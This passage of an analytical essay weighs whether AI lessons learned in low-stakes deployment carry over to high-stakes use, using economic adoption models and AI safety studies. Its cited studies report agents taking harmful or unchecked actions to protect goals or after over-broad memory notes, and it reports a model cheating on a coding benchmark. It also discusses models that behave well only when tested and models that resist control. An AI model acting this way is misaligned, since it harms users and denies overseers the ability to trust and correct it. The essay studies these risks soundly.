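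High stakes can also push a model towards harm, because important work gives it a stronger reason to finish. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, made an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, choose between abandoning a goal and doing something harmful to protect it. In outline, its choices followed

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × G − c × H,

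where p is the chance that it chooses harm, G is the importance of the goal and H is the severity of the harm. These two measures explained more than half of the variation in its choices. Keeping a city's electricity on is a very important goal, and the harm from a reckless way of doing it could be very severe, so raising the stakes could make the model either more or less careful.

The model chose harm more often when it had to respond with a tool call than when it could write freely. It chose harm less often when it had to discover the conflict by reading through a mailbox, but mostly because it never reached the point of deciding. A more capable model would reach that point more often, so a low rate of harm in a long agent test may partly reflect limited ability.

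*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the developers' claim about gradual deployment. Agents first did low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent then wrote a note for its long-term memory, as many commercial agents do. In later sessions, it faced simulated high-stakes tasks in which a quick check or a question to the user would have revealed a problem.

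Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With them, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%. The notes came only from coding, but they were about as harmful in everyday tasks such as payments. The difference in stakes was clear, since another model rated the chores 2 out of 10 and the later tasks 9.

The transfer rate here was negative, as it may have been for companies' second acquisitions. This was partly because the notes turned permission for one chore into a general rule. Of 599 sampled notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. But agents also took more unsafe actions when they had only the original conversation, with its context intact, so better notes would solve only part of the problem.

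The agents were arguably following a preference the user had expressed, and the experiment loaded the notes automatically, whereas a real agent might not retrieve them for an unrelated task. The effect also varied between models. Notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, but hardly affected Claude Fable 5. Liang and colleagues found that a note's breadth didn't consistently predict how much harm it would do. To tell whether routine work has made an agent careless, a developer would therefore have to load its notes into simulated high-stakes tasks and see what it does, rather than just read them.

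## When it pays to start with low-stakes uses

Starting with low-stakes uses can make sense even if few lessons carry over, because it limits the damage if AI turns out to be dangerous. Economists have modelled this choice, and their advice depends mainly on whether people can discover a danger without using the technology and whether they can stop using it afterwards.

### Waiting for bad news

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. A disaster damages every sector using the new technology, some more than others, and the damage grows as the technology improves. Some sectors can then switch back to the old technology, but others can't.

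Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at random, at a rate of λ per year, so each quiet year is mild evidence that there won't be one. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that it hasn't happened yet. It changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 0.05. μ falls by 0.8 percentage points a year at first, and is about 8% after 20 years without a disaster.

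A sector should switch once the gain from the new technology outweighs the expected loss from a disaster. Sectors with little to lose should switch first, and the others should follow as μ falls and the technology's advantage grows. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and a sector has a 50% chance of being stuck. The formula for the best time to switch then gives the following paths.

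| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | The same, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

Full adoption takes a little over 40 years for the slower technology and almost 60 for the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper has the same two adoption paths.

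The better technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades because its potential damage grows faster too, and because more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result depends on the damage being larger than the benefits, and it reverses in sectors where the damage would be small. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that where a security breach would be very costly, a more capable AI system can reduce the amount of AI that a firm should use, unless the firm has strong controls.

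The dates in the table deserve little weight, since Acemoglu and Lensman chose the numbers for illustration. They got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The order in which sectors switch is more useful. Firms left to themselves may not follow that order, because they consider only the damage they would suffer. For example, a social media company might profit from AI disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses could come first.

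A tax at the same rate for every sector would slow adoption but couldn't correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is better than leaving firms alone whenever firms bear only part of the damage. OpenAI voluntarily planned something similar for its Astra model. It would release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

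This is a good argument for starting with low-stakes uses, but it isn't the one that AI developers make. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, so nobody learns anything from the experience of low-damage sectors. Those sectors go first only because being stuck with the technology would do the least harm there. They made this assumption for simplicity, though they also think people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to future work.

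### Learning only by using

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes nearly the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), which is that harm comes to light only through use. This seems most plausible for harms that depend on how people respond to AI. Developers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives correct answers, but not what happens to a school when every pupil has one. Similarly, OpenAI learned only from public use that many people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

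Gans's economic model has two periods. In the first, society adopts AI to some extent x, from none (0) to everywhere (1). Full use brings a benefit of b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of d, which is larger than b. Society starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period is x. If no harm appears, the estimate falls to

μ × (1 − x) / (μ × (1 − x) + 1 − μ).

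Suppose first that society can stop using AI when it discovers harm. Full use in the first period has an expected payoff of b − μd and is certain to reveal any harm. With probability 1 − μ there is none, and society can enjoy the benefit again in the second period. If a benefit in the second period is worth a fraction δ of one in the first, the total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

Collecting the terms that contain μ shows that this is positive when

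μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

The review draft of Gans's paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff gives a plus.

Without any learning, society should use AI only if μ is below b/d. If the damage is five times the benefit, that limit is 20%. Learning raises it to 32% when δ is 0.9. If μ is 30%, society expects to lose 0.5b in the first period but gain 0.63b in the second. It is therefore worth trying AI to learn about the risk, and slowing down would only delay that learning.

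The case for speed is much weaker if adoption is irreversible, so that any harm continues wherever AI is already in use. For intermediate levels of risk, the best extent of use in the first period is then

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2μδ(d − b)).

With the same numbers as before, the best choices are as follows.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best use with no learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
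|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | full | full | full |
| 15% | full | full | 73% |
| 22% | none | full | 44% |
| 30% | none | full | none |
| 40% | none | none | none |

Partial use is best only when adoption is irreversible and the risk is moderate. An optimistic society should then hold back a little, and a slightly pessimistic one should try AI in some places. When adoption is reversible, the best choice is full use or none, partly because Gans assumes that the chance of finding harm rises in proportion to use. If the first few uses revealed most of the problems, a small trial would be more worthwhile. In a later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends such trials to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

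In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release its system immediately or must try it out in a sandbox. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether the developer should release the system or withdraw it. They prefer this approach to taxes because the regulator can't observe how dangerous the developer believes the system to be.

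Whether a developer can reverse an AI deployment depends on how it releases the model. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't do this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that after publication the developer can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Supporters of open models see this as an advantage because no single company can control who uses them. Even when a developer hosts the model itself, withdrawing it doesn't undo what users have already done with it.

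Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which have precedents in earlier waves of information technology. For these harms, Gans's argument is a useful correction to the idea that waiting is always cautious. A pause to learn about harms is worthwhile only if people can learn about them during the pause, as Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* puts it in summarizing Gans's work. But AI developers have found several of the most worrying faults in their models through tests and limited staff use, without releasing the models. They therefore have less need to learn from public use than Gans assumes, at least about faults in the models themselves.

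### When one use is weak evidence about another

Both economic models treat the danger of AI as one shared unknown. Gans uses a single number for adoption, so a year of homework help without trouble is as much evidence that AI is safe for power grids as a year of running them. Acemoglu and Lensman model a single possible disaster for the whole economy. They note that their results would be identical if each sector had its own, but this is because they assume people learn about every sector's danger equally fast, whether or not the sector has adopted the technology. If people learn about danger only through use, and each sector's danger is separate, a clean record in safe sectors doesn't make it any safer to enter the others.

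Gans's formula can include a transfer rate, τ. This extension is an illustration and not part of Gans's work. Suppose AI would be harmful in high-stakes use, and that low-stakes use to an extent x has a chance of τx, rather than x, of revealing it. If no harm appears, the estimated risk in high-stakes use falls to

μ × (1 − τx) / (μ × (1 − τx) + 1 − μ).

The table starts from a risk of 20%.

| Transfer rate | Risk after half of low-stakes uses adopt AI without trouble | Risk after all of them do |
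|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 70% | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| None | 20% | 20% |

If everything learned about safety from low-stakes uses applies to high-stakes ones, half adoption nearly halves the estimated risk. If only 30% transfers, roughly the rate Irwin and Klenow found for cost-saving experience between rival chipmakers, half adoption lowers the estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

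Such a difference can change the decision. If the damage in high-stakes use is eight times the benefit, society should go ahead only when the risk is below 12.5%. Someone who assumes full transfer will estimate the risk at 11.1% and proceed. If the true transfer rate is 30%, the risk is 17.5%, and proceeding has an expected loss of about 40% of the benefit.

Whether a longer trial would help depends on why the transfer rate is low. Low-stakes use may be able to reveal the danger but trigger the fault only occasionally, in which case a longer trial helps. With half adoption and a transfer rate of 30%, five trouble-free periods bring the risk down to 10%. But the 30% may instead be the chance that low-stakes use can reveal this kind of danger at all. In that case, no amount of trouble-free low-stakes use can bring the risk below about 15%, just as more flights of Ariane 4 could never have exposed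 the fault that destroyed Ariane 5. Only tests that reproduce the high-stakes conditions, or high-stakes use itself, can lower it further.

The table also understates the value of starting small, because in both economic models learning only helps society decide whether to continue and never makes the technology safer. But a developer that practises finding and fixing faults may make it safer, even if the developer's clean record is weak evidence of safety.

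### A first attempt with no second

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can practise only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that this practice can't prepare them for the first AI that could. They say safety methods have to work on that AI the first time, because nobody will be left to improve them if they fail. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve for repairs after launch.

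In Gans's terms, they believe the damage is enormous and irreversible and the transfer rate is low. The damage alone changes the answer. If the damage were a million times the benefit, even partial use would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below roughly one in a million, which no developer could establish from experience.

Christiano's distinction between low and high stakes helps explain why the transfer rate matters so much in this argument. A low-stakes system doesn't need its earlier lessons to transfer because, as Christiano argues in his post on low-stakes alignment, its developer can keep retraining it on new situations with little harm. When the stakes are high, the lessons do have to transfer, and the developer can't safely test whether they will by just trying the system.

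Some AI researchers are more hopeful about repeated correction. A post on Anthropic's alignment science blog describes an approach called Bumpers, in which developers look for warning signs of misalignment, fix what they find, and repeat until no signs remain. They then release the system gradually and make further repairs if they find new signs while monitoring it. The approach depends on the hypothesis that this process will probably converge after fairly few rounds.

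The Bumpers approach and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument differ partly on whether a lack of warning signs is evidence of safety. If a model can recognize tests and behave well in them, repairs could remove the warning signs without fixing the problem. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people will "be able to trick us successfully", and that many current schemes will then stop working. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests give some support to both views, because milder cases came first but didn't show how serious the behaviour could become.

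Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest if a sharp line separates AIs that can't cause a catastrophe from those that can. It weakens if there is a long stretch in between, where an AI can do serious harm that people survive and learn from. Nobody knows how long that stretch will be. Developers can lengthen it somewhat by limiting what a powerful model can access, as long as the limits hold.

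### How big the steps are

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. But some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. He told Fortune that OpenAI's argument that one system will have much the same impact as the next isn't quite convincing (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). In the same article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, warns that gradual release may expose the public to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them.

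Miles Brundage, the former policy lead, objects to OpenAI's description of GPT-2 as a product of its old, discontinuous view of progress. He says OpenAI released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, which is fully consistent with its current philosophy. He worries more about the burden of proof, because he thinks OpenAI's account implies that people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they act, and that otherwise the company can "just keep shipping". If low-stakes use is weak evidence about high-stakes use, that rule is dangerous, because people may have found no evidence of a serious risk only because they haven't looked where it would appear.

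Frequent small steps may not be enough if they come too quickly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman, and Gans, treat separately. People learn both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. Some side effects appear only once the technology is in wide use and enough time has passed. The paper assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down. In its model, a regulator limits how far a company can scale up in each period and adjusts the limit as evidence comes in.

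They prove that this speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. Roughly, a company with so much to gain will go slower than the limit only if it sees a good reason to, and society then benefits from its caution too. The proof shows what form the rule should take, but a regulator would still have to judge the risks and benefits to set the limit.

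Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the risk of training a stronger AI model from the risk of operating one. The training risk depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long the advance takes, while the operating risk accumulates every month. Going slower therefore increases the total operating risk without reducing the training risk, unless developers use the time to make AI safer.

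Gan proposes that a company first put all of its computing power into safety research, and then develop AI along the path it would otherwise have taken. In an example scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control over AI. Under one version of the plan, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

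This plan also depends on transfer, because the early research has to protect against much stronger models that don't exist yet. Gan calculates that the plan requires research to be up to 21% more productive than the minimum any plan would need, and that this margin grows if early knowledge loses value as AI advances. Replacing early release with early research does, however, avoid exposing the public while the lessons accumulate.

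### Slow spread and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much less worried about sudden steps. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because organizations and laws change slowly. They expect it to spread especially slowly in safety-critical work, where mistakes have serious consequences and regulation is strict. They want governments to build resilience rather than restrict AI to a few trusted companies. By resilience they mean society's capacity to withstand and recover from harms that nobody can predict in detail.

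If they are right, the transfer rate matters less. A hospital that introduces an AI system in one ward, checks the results for a year and then adds another ward gains direct experience of hospital work, so it doesn't have to rely on lessons from chatbots. Resilience also reduces the damage, so it is reasonable to accept a higher chance of harm. Gans points out that when adoption is reversible, reducing the damage also makes learning from early use less valuable, because there is less harm for the lessons to prevent.

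Slow adoption does less to protect people who never adopted the system. Hugging Face didn't choose to let OpenAI's models into its computers, so its own caution about adopting AI couldn't have kept them out. The hospital's pace is also a poor guide to how quickly AI companies adopt their own models, since those companies have the expertise and a strong motive to move fast.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

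In November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said the companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

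Anthropic had already described one model that it used only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used "Model 2" heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release.

Internal use avoids the most obvious danger, which is giving a powerful model to millions of people, some of them malicious. It is also easier to reverse, because the company can shut the model down without taking a product away from customers. But relying on internal use would widen the gap between what the public has experienced and what the most advanced models can do. Suppose a company releases only every third generation of its models, and 70% of the lessons from public use carry over from one generation to the next, as Benkard estimated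 for Lockheed's airliners. Then only 34% would carry over from one public release to the next. The true figure for AI may be different, but skipping generations would make any loss larger.

The company's staff would still learn about the faults in each generation of its models, but much less about how ordinary people use the models or how criminals attack them. Lawmakers, hospitals and rival developers would learn only what the company chose to tell them or had to. If the company later released a model, or somebody stole one, the rest of society would face several generations of progress at once.

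Internal use is not necessarily low-stakes either. A model that writes a company's code and generates training data can affect the next model, including its safety. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so not releasing a model doesn't confine the harm to its developer. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

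As a middle course, companies might keep the strongest models to themselves but sell products built on them for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. This resembles the regulatory sandbox, except that the companies would choose the fields. They would probably know more than a regulator about what their models can do, but they would also profit from the choice. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* objects that deciding who gets access to frontier AI is a new form of power, and that nobody has settled who should hold it.

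Governments could recover some of the lost information by requiring reports on models the public never sees. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, originally called for reports on the risks of internal use. Such reports could warn officials about a dangerous model before its release, but they wouldn't give a hospital or a power company any practice in using the model.
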